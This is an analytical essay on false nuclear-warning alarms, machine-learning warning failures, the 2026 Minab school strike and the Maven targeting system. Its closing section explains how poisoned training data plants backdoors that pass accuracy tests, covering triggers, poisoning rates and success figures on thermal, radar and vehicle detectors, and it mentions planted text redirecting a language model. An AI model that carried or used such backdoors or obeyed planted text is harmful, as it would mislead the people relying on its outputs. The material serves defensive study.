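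Brown wrote that the threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, an Air Force history page, reports that the test data lasted three minutes and that NORAD formally assessed after eight minutes that no attack was under way. The six- and eight-minute figures may refer to different decisions.

Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown reported to Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Smith gives a more alarming account in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, published on the military's own website, saying that command centers notified the president and began preparing nuclear forces. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but Carter would have known whether anyone had called him, so Brown's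 account is probably the better one on that point.

NORAD was testing its new computer system, 427M, with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported at the time, based on Pentagon briefings, that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion.

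NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), summarized a review board's four-month investigation in a letter to the Air Force chief of staff. The board could not reproduce the exact failure of the device involved, the Message Generator Recorder. Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both, but Smith writes that testers ran the simulation on the live system when they should have used an off-line backup, which would make it a human error.

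Whatever the immediate cause, NORAD was testing software on computers connected to the live warning system. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had asked for a separate test system but was refused for lack of money.

Brown told Carter that the military had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer without advance coordination and warning. Less than four months later, test data was taken as real twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On March 5 a new radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one. On March 6 an operator in Australia, following a mistaken order from Colorado, put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real.

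Neither event caused an alert, because generals were monitoring both tests. For the second test, NORAD had also briefed all participants 72 hours ahead and set up an open telephone line between them. These new precautions made the error easy to recognize but did not keep test data out of the live system. Hartinger's letter promising that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition is dated eight days after the second event.

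### May and June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

The next false warnings came from a device that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD sent the other command posts a constant stream of test messages to show that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip in the device randomly changed some of the zeros to twos in messages to only some posts. In common digital codes, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one bad circuit can turn a 0 into a 2.

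On May 28 SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000, but nobody raised an alert. The June 3 incident was far more serious. The times below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which is another memo from Brown to Carter, and the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, which is a NORAD chronology.

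| Minutes after first false display | What happened on June 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon opens a missile display conference; 220 missiles then appear, all shown as having already landed |
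| 15 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32–33 | The conference ends, then SAC's alert |

SAC had telephoned NORAD soon after the first display and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the numbers differed between posts.

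The alarm still lasted half an hour. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that kind of conference automatically triggered protective steps, and an aircraft took off as a result. The president's airborne command post had also taxied into position for takeoff before an officer told it to hold, according to a Defense Department account in the National Security Archive's collection.

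NORAD could not easily find the fault because its own screens received data by a different route and never showed the false missiles. It also had no display of what it was sending to others. After June 3, its engineers added software to catch a repeat and ran the computers in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the error. The error recurred on June 6, and the new software did not stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the backup post's showed 2,020.

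SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although everyone knew about the fault from three days before. NORAD rejected the data within four minutes, and the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, confirms that the alarm never reached the level of a threat assessment conference. SAC did not end its alert for 17 minutes.

The diagnosis of a faulty cheap chip was not certain. Random twos explain the figures 200, 220 and 2,020, but they don't obviously explain 9,000 or six. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The contractor's analysis still blamed the chip, and switching to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software avoided the faulty part of the system.

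A famous story may date from that first June night. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, describes how Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dates this to November 1979, but *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) dates it to June 3, 1980. June fits better because the alarm that night began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the displays jumped from 200 to 2,020.

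### The repairs and what they left undone

NORAD removed the missile count from its line-test messages. It also added a screen showing its outgoing messages and an alarm for any that reported an attack. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check. The sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether anything changed on the way. This works only if the sender calculates the number before the message reaches the faulty part. If the chip had inserted its twos before that calculation, the check would have missed them. NORAD therefore added software that tracked each message through the whole preparation process and compared the output with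 the input.

Bowsher (1985), head of Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that fixing a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures had cost over $16 million. Most of the money had little to do with the chip. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) prices a separate test facility in Colorado Springs at $16 million. NORAD had earlier been refused this kind of system.

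GAO considered the test-data and chip failures preventable. It expected sensors to keep reporting launches by mistake, because no designer can anticipate every object that might look like a missile. Bowsher testified that by 1985 NORAD had dealt with the specific faults of 1979 and 1980, but that "false events have not stopped."

He also described how NORAD and the other command posts processed data differently, so they could reach different assessments from the same input. No alarm had yet exposed this problem. The Air Force had recognized it in 1980, but about half the differences remained five years later.

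Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, since people had evaluated the data correctly at every step and starting a bomber's engines is reversible. But they worried about whether controllers could have handled a real attack if false data had preceded it. Bowsher thought American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Brown feared that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one.

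Wright suggests that a real Soviet launch could have coincided with a false warning. The Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year. If the tests had been spread evenly, the chance of one falling within the 32 minutes of the June 3 alarm would have been about one in 300. The chance of at least one such coincidence grows with the number of alarms. A false alarm during a political crisis was probably the greater danger, because a crisis lasts for days or weeks and is therefore more likely to overlap with one.

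### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, computers at Serpukhov-15, a command center near Moscow, reported that an American missile was on its way, and later reported four more. The data came from Oko, a new network of infrared satellites. Relations with Washington were unusually bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

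The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. He later gave three reasons: he had learned to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles, not five; he did not fully trust the new system; and ground radar had still found nothing after several minutes.

Investigators traced the error to a rare alignment of the sun, high clouds and the satellites' elongated orbits. Engineers later corrected it by cross-checking with a satellite in geostationary orbit, which observed the same area from another angle.

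Petrov was right, but some of his reasons were stronger than others. Soviet radars could not see beyond the horizon, and a missile from the United States would have spent much of its half-hour flight below it. The lack of radar detections in the first minutes was therefore weak evidence of a false alarm. His strongest argument was that the United States would begin a war with a much larger attack, but this did not rule out an accidental launch or a small first salvo meant to destroy Soviet command posts. The same argument would have failed in November 1979, when the false warning showed an attack as large as a real one was expected to be.

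There is less evidence about Petrov's decision than about the American cases. Most of it comes from what he and his commander, General Yuri Votintsev, said years later, and accounts differ on whether Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false or held back the report. It is also unclear what his superiors would have done if he had reported the attack as real. Still, he was the first person in a position to stop the warning, and he had little help from the procedures.

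### Hawaii 2018: a drill becomes a public warning

On January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was inbound and that this was not a drill. The warning began with a drill, not with a failed sensor or computer. According to the Federal Communications Commission's investigation, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency started the drill unannounced by playing a recorded message that contained the word "exercise" but also the words "this is not a drill." An officer who believed the message was real selected the live alert, and the software let that one person send it to the whole state.

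US Pacific Command confirmed within minutes that there had been no launch. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because it had no message ready for withdrawing an alert.

In January 2025, Los Angeles County sent nearly 10 million people a wildfire evacuation warning meant for one area near the Kenneth Fire. A congressional report found that officials had marked the correct area, but that the boundary was probably lost on its way to the federal alert network.

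These cases are weak evidence of how often military warning fails, because civil alerts go straight to the public, with no other command post to question them. They do show that drills can still be mistaken for real events, and messages damaged in transit, with newer computers than those of 1980. The public did not learn of the May 1980 false warning until 2012, so any comparable military failures from 2025 and 2026 would probably still be secret.

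### Which cross-check worked

| False warning | Where the fault lay | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Test data on live displays | Direct sensor data showed no attack |
| March 5 and 6, 1980 | Test data marked or matched as real | Staff knew a test was under way |
| Mid-March 1980 | Uncertain prediction of where a real missile would land | More tracking data |
| May and June 1980 | Outgoing messages | Direct sensor data, implausible numbers and disagreement between posts |
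| September 1983 | Satellite | The small number of missiles, distrust of a new system and no radar confirmation |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Drill procedure and alert software | Military confirmation that nothing had been launched |

Dual phenomenology is a defense against sensor errors such as the one Petrov faced. It could not prevent the chip from causing an alarm, because the chip altered the message after NORAD had combined the sensor data. The other posts needed sensor data that bypassed NORAD's computers, but they received only some of it. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data to all four posts, but the northern radars that watched for land-based missiles sent theirs only to NORAD.

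When SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles on June 3, its officers therefore had no direct link to the radars that were supposedly tracking them. They could check the satellites and telephone NORAD. If the satellite link had been down that night, they would have relied much more on the telephone call.

### What carries over to learned software

The case for a separate route to the sensor data applies to machine learning with little change. If a model gives officers a score for the chance of an attack, they should also be able to see the sensor detections behind that score on a display that does not depend on the model. A display that shows only data the model has already filtered would not give them an independent check.

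The other clues in 1980 were that the chip produced random numbers and that the numbers differed between posts. A future false warning may lack both. A trained model tends to produce output that resembles its training examples, so its mistakes can look reasonable. If all four posts ran the same model on the same data, they would make the same mistake. Bowsher was right that posts with different software could reach conflicting assessments in an emergency, but identical software removes the chance that one post will notice another's error.

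Transmission checks would not help either. If a model mistakes glare for a missile, every later computer can pass on its conclusion perfectly.

Errors in learned software may be easier to reproduce than the chip's fault. A fixed model will usually repeat an error when given exactly the same input, if operators have saved that input, the model version and the settings. Reproducing the error is harder if the model's output is partly random or the model keeps learning while in use. Operators would need much better records than NORAD kept before June 1980.

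A learned model may be harder to repair than faulty hardware. NORAD's engineers could bypass a suspect circuit, but a model may have no single faulty part to replace. Retraining it on the image that fooled it may leave it vulnerable to a slightly different image and may change how it handles others. Even with a simple hardware fault, the software NORAD added after one failure did not prevent the next.

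Test data pose a special problem because a warning model would have learned largely from simulated attacks. It might recognize a test scenario like that of November 1979 better than anything else, and could respond with its highest confidence. Something outside the model has to mark the data as a test, but that mark can also be wrong, as the switch in Australia shows.

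## Biased, outdated and missing data

The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 came from faulty equipment and from tests that leaked onto live displays. A warning system can also fail when all its equipment works, because its data do not match the world. This can happen for four reasons. Real attacks are too rare to train a model on, so developers use simulations. Conditions change after training. Labels and databases go out of date. Agencies also collect the most data on threats they already suspect. All four problems arise without deliberate tampering with training data.

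### Too few attacks to learn from

Without real nuclear attacks to test on, nobody can measure how often a prediction model would miss one. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 percent of attacks, testers would have to run it through about 300 real ones without a miss.

Simulated examples can work well for narrower tasks. In a 2021 paper, *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich and colleagues trained models entirely on computer-generated radar images of ten types of military vehicle, then tested them on real ones. Differences between the synthetic and real images caused serious trouble at first, but the researchers raised accuracy above 95 percent by varying the training images and combining several models. They could tell which changes helped only because they had real images of the same vehicles. Developers of an attack-prediction model have no equivalent real data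 to test against.

Mixing real and simulated data creates another risk. If the quiet periods in the training data come from real sensors and the attacks come from a simulator, the model could learn to tell them apart by the simulator's unnaturally clean background. It would then score almost perfectly in testing but could miss a real attack, which would have ordinary background noise.

Simulations also reflect their designers' expectations. Petrov rejected the 1983 alarm partly because he had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack. A model trained on scenarios based on the same doctrine would tend to dismiss any warning of a small attack, even a correct one.

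Even a model trained on realistic simulations can overstate the chance of an attack, because developers often balance the training data to include enough examples of the rare event. If half the training cases are attacks, a score of 99 percent means that the evidence is 99 times more probable in an attack than in a quiet period. If the true chance of an attack beforehand is one in a million, the same evidence raises it to only about one in 10,000. Developers can correct the score if they know how common attacks are, but nobody knows the true rate for nuclear war.

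### Distribution shift and calibration

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Things can look different, as when snow covers vehicles that a model learned to recognize in summer, or become more or less frequent, as when a crisis brings more flights and troop movements. The same observation can also take on a new meaning. If a country starts moving its mobile missiles every week as a routine precaution, movement becomes a much weaker sign that it is preparing for war, but a model trained on data from earlier years will still treat it as a strong one.

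If a warning model is trained on peacetime data, its inputs would probably differ most from that data in a crisis, when both sides disperse their forces, change their communications and behave in ways the data do not include.

Shift is most dangerous when it ruins a model's calibration, so that its confidence stays high while its accuracy falls. To measure calibration, testers can sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

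calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 95 percent confidence, and 90 percent of them are correct. It gives another 400 at 70 percent confidence, and half are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 20 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11 points.

A low calibration error can hide the errors that matter most in warning. If a system processes a million cases with no attack and raises ten false alarms at 99 percent confidence, those alarms add only about 0.001 percentage points to its calibration error. A system that reported the same tiny chance of attack every day could also be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would never warn anyone. Testers therefore need to measure calibration separately for the alarms and check how well the system detects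 attacks.

A model that is well calibrated in the laboratory may not stay that way when its input data changes. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested image models on increasingly distorted pictures. Accuracy fell and calibration generally worsened as the distortion grew. Adjusting a model's confidence to fit the original data did not reliably correct its calibration on the distorted data.

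### Measured results on military and satellite images

Public accuracy figures for military systems are scarce and old. The best-known ones concern Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 by applying image recognition to drone video. Google was its first major technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took its place (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Palantir's Maven Smart System is one of the few AI fusion systems with a public combat record. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, then proposes which unit should strike a target and how.

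UNDEF's Spanish-language article *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* gives Maven's overall accuracy at identifying objects as about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Bloomberg published the same figures in February 2024 and reported that Maven's accuracy could drop to about 30 percent on a snowy day. The figures therefore describe a system at least two years older than the one the United States used against Iran. They also do not include how often Maven reported objects that were not there.

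A US Air Force result from 2021 shows both distribution shift and poor calibration. Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental missile-recognition program that appeared to be right about 90 percent of the time. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile taken at a slant by one sensor. It was right only about 25 percent of the time on images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead by another sensor. Simpson called it "confidently wrong." If the program's stated confidence was still 90 percent, its calibration error was 65 percentage points.

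The most careful public test on satellite images also dates from 2021. It is part of WILDS, a set of tests by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues that measure how well models perform on data that differ from their training data. A model had to classify buildings and land use into 62 categories, including educational institutions and military facilities. The researchers trained it on images taken before 2013 and tested it on places that were not in those images.

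| Images in the test | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst region |
|---|---|---|
| Same period as the training images | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| 2016 and later | 53.0% | 32.3% |

Average accuracy fell by less than seven points, but that figure obscures a much larger drop in Africa, the worst region, where accuracy fell to almost half.

Image recognition has improved greatly since 2021, so these figures don't measure how well a current system would do. But the cause of the failures remains, because testers can still check a model only against conditions they have thought of. The Air Force program seemed to work well until someone changed the viewing angle.

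### The Minab school strike

A perfectly accurate image model would not help if commanders relied on an old database entry instead of a new image. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

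The intended target was apparently a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The school was fewer than 100 yards away and had once been inside the base's perimeter (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The timeline below draws on three accounts of the evidence: Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarizes a CNN investigation; a Washington Post imagery analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026); and Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026.

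| Date | Evidence about the site |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound |
| 2015–2016 | A barrier and separate entrances appear |
| 2017–2018 | Images show a play area, painted walls and a soccer pitch |
| 2019 | An analyst records the changes in a tool with no link to the main targeting database |
| December 2025 | An image shows dozens of children in the schoolyard |
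| February 2026 | The US database still lists the site as military |

The United States therefore had the correct information for about seven years, but not in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which held the official targeting data. The MIDB dates from the 1980s, and people update it by hand. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), was years behind schedule.

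According to CNN's sources, both databases flagged their information on targets in Iran as needing an update before use, but senior commanders approved the strike lists anyway to "speed things up." Analysts had thousands of targets to update and started with the ones that might move or that threatened American forces. A fixed naval site was a low priority, so they did not update its record, which was more than ten years old.

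Earlier priorities may have contributed, since an agency that rarely looks at a site is less likely to notice that it has changed. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy.

The Pentagon had also cut the civilian-harm team at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike.

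### What is established about AI's part, and what is disputed

There is strong evidence that a US missile hit the school and that outdated intelligence contributed. The UN mission attributed the strike to the United States, officials described the outdated record to several news organizations, and anyone can check the satellite images. The account of what happened inside CENTCOM rests mostly on anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has kept its review secret.

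According to Bloomberg's sources, military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They said some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Maven had also cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

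Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies," and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign also blamed people. Crootof (2026) compared Minab in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* with the US strikes in Afghanistan that hit a hospital in 2015 and killed ten civilians in 2021. The headline of Erfan's article goes further than the article itself, which lists AI as one of several causes.

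Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used with Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive role in choosing the school as a target.

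Much of the dispute is about what would have happened without Maven. Staff who built the list by hand from the same record could also have included the school, so Maven probably did not create the error. But its speed may have made the error harder to catch, since an analyst with several hours might have opened a recent satellite image. An analyst who believed the software had checked the record would also have had less reason to open one. Both effects are possible even if Maven worked as designed, and nobody outside the Pentagon can yet judge how large they were.

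*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, says the investigators sent their findings to CENTCOM in April. Officials disagreed about why the military had skipped the Defense Intelligence Agency's standard post-strike review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources said the review and the investigation could have run at the same time, while another official said the investigation replaced the review. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections, and the findings were still unpublished on October 23.

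The clearest reported change in targeting since the strike is that Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, check for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people missed. These functions could catch a record that conflicts with a recent image, but they would not have found the 2019 note unless someone had also connected the tool that held it. Commanders could also override the new flags, as they reportedly overrode the old ones. CNN's sources said that CENTCOM had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, so other commanders could not learn from them while strikes continued.

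Minab was an error in choosing a target, not a false warning of attack, but the lesson also applies to any warning system that uses stored records. An infrared satellite measures a launch as it happens, but the software interpreting it may look up what the site is for and which missiles it holds. If the record describes a new missile base as a civilian spaceport, or the reverse, a perfect detection can lead to the wrong assessment.

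### Maven in Somalia

The civilian-harm monitor Airwars published a longer-term study of Maven in November 2026, in partnership with the news site The Intercept. Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book on the program. The study compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

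| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

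The rise in the share of harmful strikes is weak evidence because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine. If the true risk had not changed and strikes were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities," which loosened the rules on strikes there. The study could not separate strikes that used AI from those that did not. Airwars reported elsewhere that a military spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

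Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced civilian harm. The data support this limited conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased harm. Shabibi acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is nearly impossible with so little disclosure.

A more informative case in the study comes from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, a farm worker named Barakat, the people inside were three laborers on their way home. The attack killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the error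 was in judging it a threat, for which an image of a vehicle gives little evidence.

### RYaN and indicators that reward alarm

Collectors can also bias a warning system by looking mainly for signs of what they fear. In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began RYaN, a worldwide effort to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack, named after the Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". They reasoned that an enemy could not prepare a first strike without leaving traces, so officers abroad should watch for them.

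Moscow sent its stations lists of indicators. Officers in London had to count lit windows at the Ministry of Defence at night and watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, pointed out that British donors were unpaid. A later catalog in East German files contains 292 indicators.

Gordievsky said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow treated the reports as grounds for concern and asked for more. Officers risked little by sending a false alarm but could look lazy if they sent nothing.

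The program also lacked a proper baseline. Lit windows are evidence of war preparations only if they are more common before a war than at other times, and cleaners working late can light them on any night. Small errors in weighing such signs compound quickly. Suppose a sign is equally likely whether or not an attack is coming, but an analyst treats it as twice as likely before an attack. After ten such reports, the analyst's estimated odds of attack will be 1,024 times as high, although none of the reports is evidence of one.

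The KGB used a computer model as well. A 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the US government released in 2015, describes a database of about 40,000 weighted items on military, economic and political strength. The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power relative to it. Its designers considered 60 safe and 40 dangerously low, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Despite its apparent precision, the score measured Soviet weakness and contained no direct evidence that anyone was planning an attack. The designers had assumed that weakness made an attack more likely.

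Accounts differ on how much RYaN influenced Soviet leaders. The advisory board thought the 1983 war scare was real and dangerous, but some later historians argue that leaders in Moscow never seriously expected an attack that autumn. The claim that officers sent reports they did not believe depends heavily on Gordievsky, although the East German files confirm that the program and its indicators existed.

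A machine learning model trained on RYaN reports would inherit this bias, because it would learn which observations officers chose to report, not which ones came before an attack. A model can also reinforce the bias by directing new collection. Suppose two regions each have ten suspicious events a month, but one gets 80 percent of the surveillance. Analysts record eight events there and two in the other region. If the model assigns next month's surveillance in proportion to those counts, the split stays at 80 to 20, and analysts cannot tell from the data that both regions have the same number of events.

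### The missed attack of October 7, 2023

The same problem can lead analysts to miss an attack, when they give little weight to signs of something they do not expect. Cameras, radars, underground sensors and remotely operated guns lined Israel's border with Gaza on October 7, 2023, when Hamas and allied groups broke through into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

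The New York Times reported in 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages more than a year before the attack of October 7, 2023. The plan described a rocket barrage, drones to disable the border cameras and automated guns, and a mass assault across the border. Officers judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, the signals-intelligence unit, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border cameras had also reported unusual training by Hamas for months.

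According to The New York Times, Unit 8200 had also stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios about a year before the attack because it considered this a waste of effort. The assumption that Hamas was not planning a war thus led the unit to stop collecting some of the data that might have shown otherwise.

In the last hours, Israeli intelligence noticed that dozens of phones in Gaza had switched to Israeli SIM cards. Commanders discussed this and other signs during the night but thought Hamas was probably conducting an exercise. The Israeli military's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had expected a ground attack through at most eight points on the border, but Hamas used more than 60 routes.

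Automated surveillance was to blame for part of what followed. Hamas drones and snipers disabled cameras, communication towers and remote guns in the first minutes of the attack, so commanders could not see its size or direction. Confidence in the barrier had also made it easier to keep fewer troops nearby. Some former officers told The Washington Post in 2024 that Unit 8200's emphasis on AI had weakened a culture in which junior analysts could take warnings directly to senior commanders.

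But the sensors and the people watching them had picked up many of the signs beforehand. Officers examined and dismissed those signs, and the public record contains no good evidence that software did so. A trained model might have done no better, since it would have learned about Hamas attacks mostly from rockets and small raids, the same history that had misled the officers.

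## Poisoned training data and planted text

The Israeli officers who misjudged Hamas had drawn the wrong lesson from real events. An enemy could also cause such errors deliberately through data poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the finished model misbehaves. If a warning system uses a language model to read intelligence reports, an enemy may not need to touch the training data, because text planted in a report can redirect the model while it is running.

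### How a backdoor passes an accuracy test

Some poisoning lowers a model's overall performance. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) studies one such attack, in which attackers swap labels in the training data of a radar system that recognizes human movements. Testers have a good chance of noticing this kind of poisoning because the model makes more mistakes on ordinary data.

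A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a colored patch, a warm object or a phrase. To plant one, an attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training examples and gives those examples the wrong label. The model learns to connect the trigger with the wrong answer, while still learning the normal task from the untouched examples.

An ordinary accuracy test misses this because the test data do not contain the trigger. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time but always fails when it sees a pattern that occurs naturally in one image in a million. A test on 10,000 images has a 99 percent chance of containing no such image, and the model will score about 95 percent.

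A backdoor can still have side effects. The post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* compared poisoned language models with cleanly trained ones. Accuracy barely changed on three standard tests but shifted by −7.5 to +10 points on a fourth. Detecting those shifts required a clean model for comparison, which a buyer usually doesn't have.

A backdoor in an object detector can make it miss an object, mislabel one or report one that is not there, according to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026). In a warning system, these errors would mean a missed attack, a misidentified missile or a false alarm.

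### Results on infrared, radar and overhead images

Researchers have planted backdoors in models for several types of sensor. In *Physical Backdoor* (Yin, Lou and colleagues, 2024), a backdoored thermal-image detector labeled a car as a person when the car carried a patch of a chosen temperature. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) tested a model that identifies types of radio signal. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025), a small metal reflector fooled a short-range radar that recognizes hand movements. In *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Dutch research organization TNO attacked detectors trained on photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

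| Data | Share poisoned | How often the trigger worked | Performance without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal images (Yin and colleagues) | 1% | 53% | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Thermal images (Yin and colleagues) | 5% | 92.5% | Down by less than 1 point |
| Radio signals | 5% | About 95% | Maintained |
| Short-range radar (Bi and colleagues) | 40% | 84% | About 90–95% |
| Military vehicles (Liezenga and colleagues) | 20% | 5–10% | Down from 95% to 88–92% |
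| Military vehicles (Liezenga and colleagues) | 40% | 35–52% | Down from 94–95% to 62–77% |

The military result is much weaker than the others. The attack worked about half the time at best, and only with so much poisoned data that the drop in ordinary performance would probably have revealed it. The detectors also mislabeled many images that had no patch, often at a similar rate, so the patch may have had little effect.

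The number of poisoned images does not explain the difference. One percent of the thermal collection is at most about 135 images, while 20 percent of the military collection is up to 290. The placement of the trigger may explain more, since Yin and colleagues put it on every targeted car and scaled it to the car's size, while the TNO team put it in the corner of the picture. *BadDet+* (2026) also found that existing attacks on object detectors still failed in some cases even with a much larger share of poisoned data.

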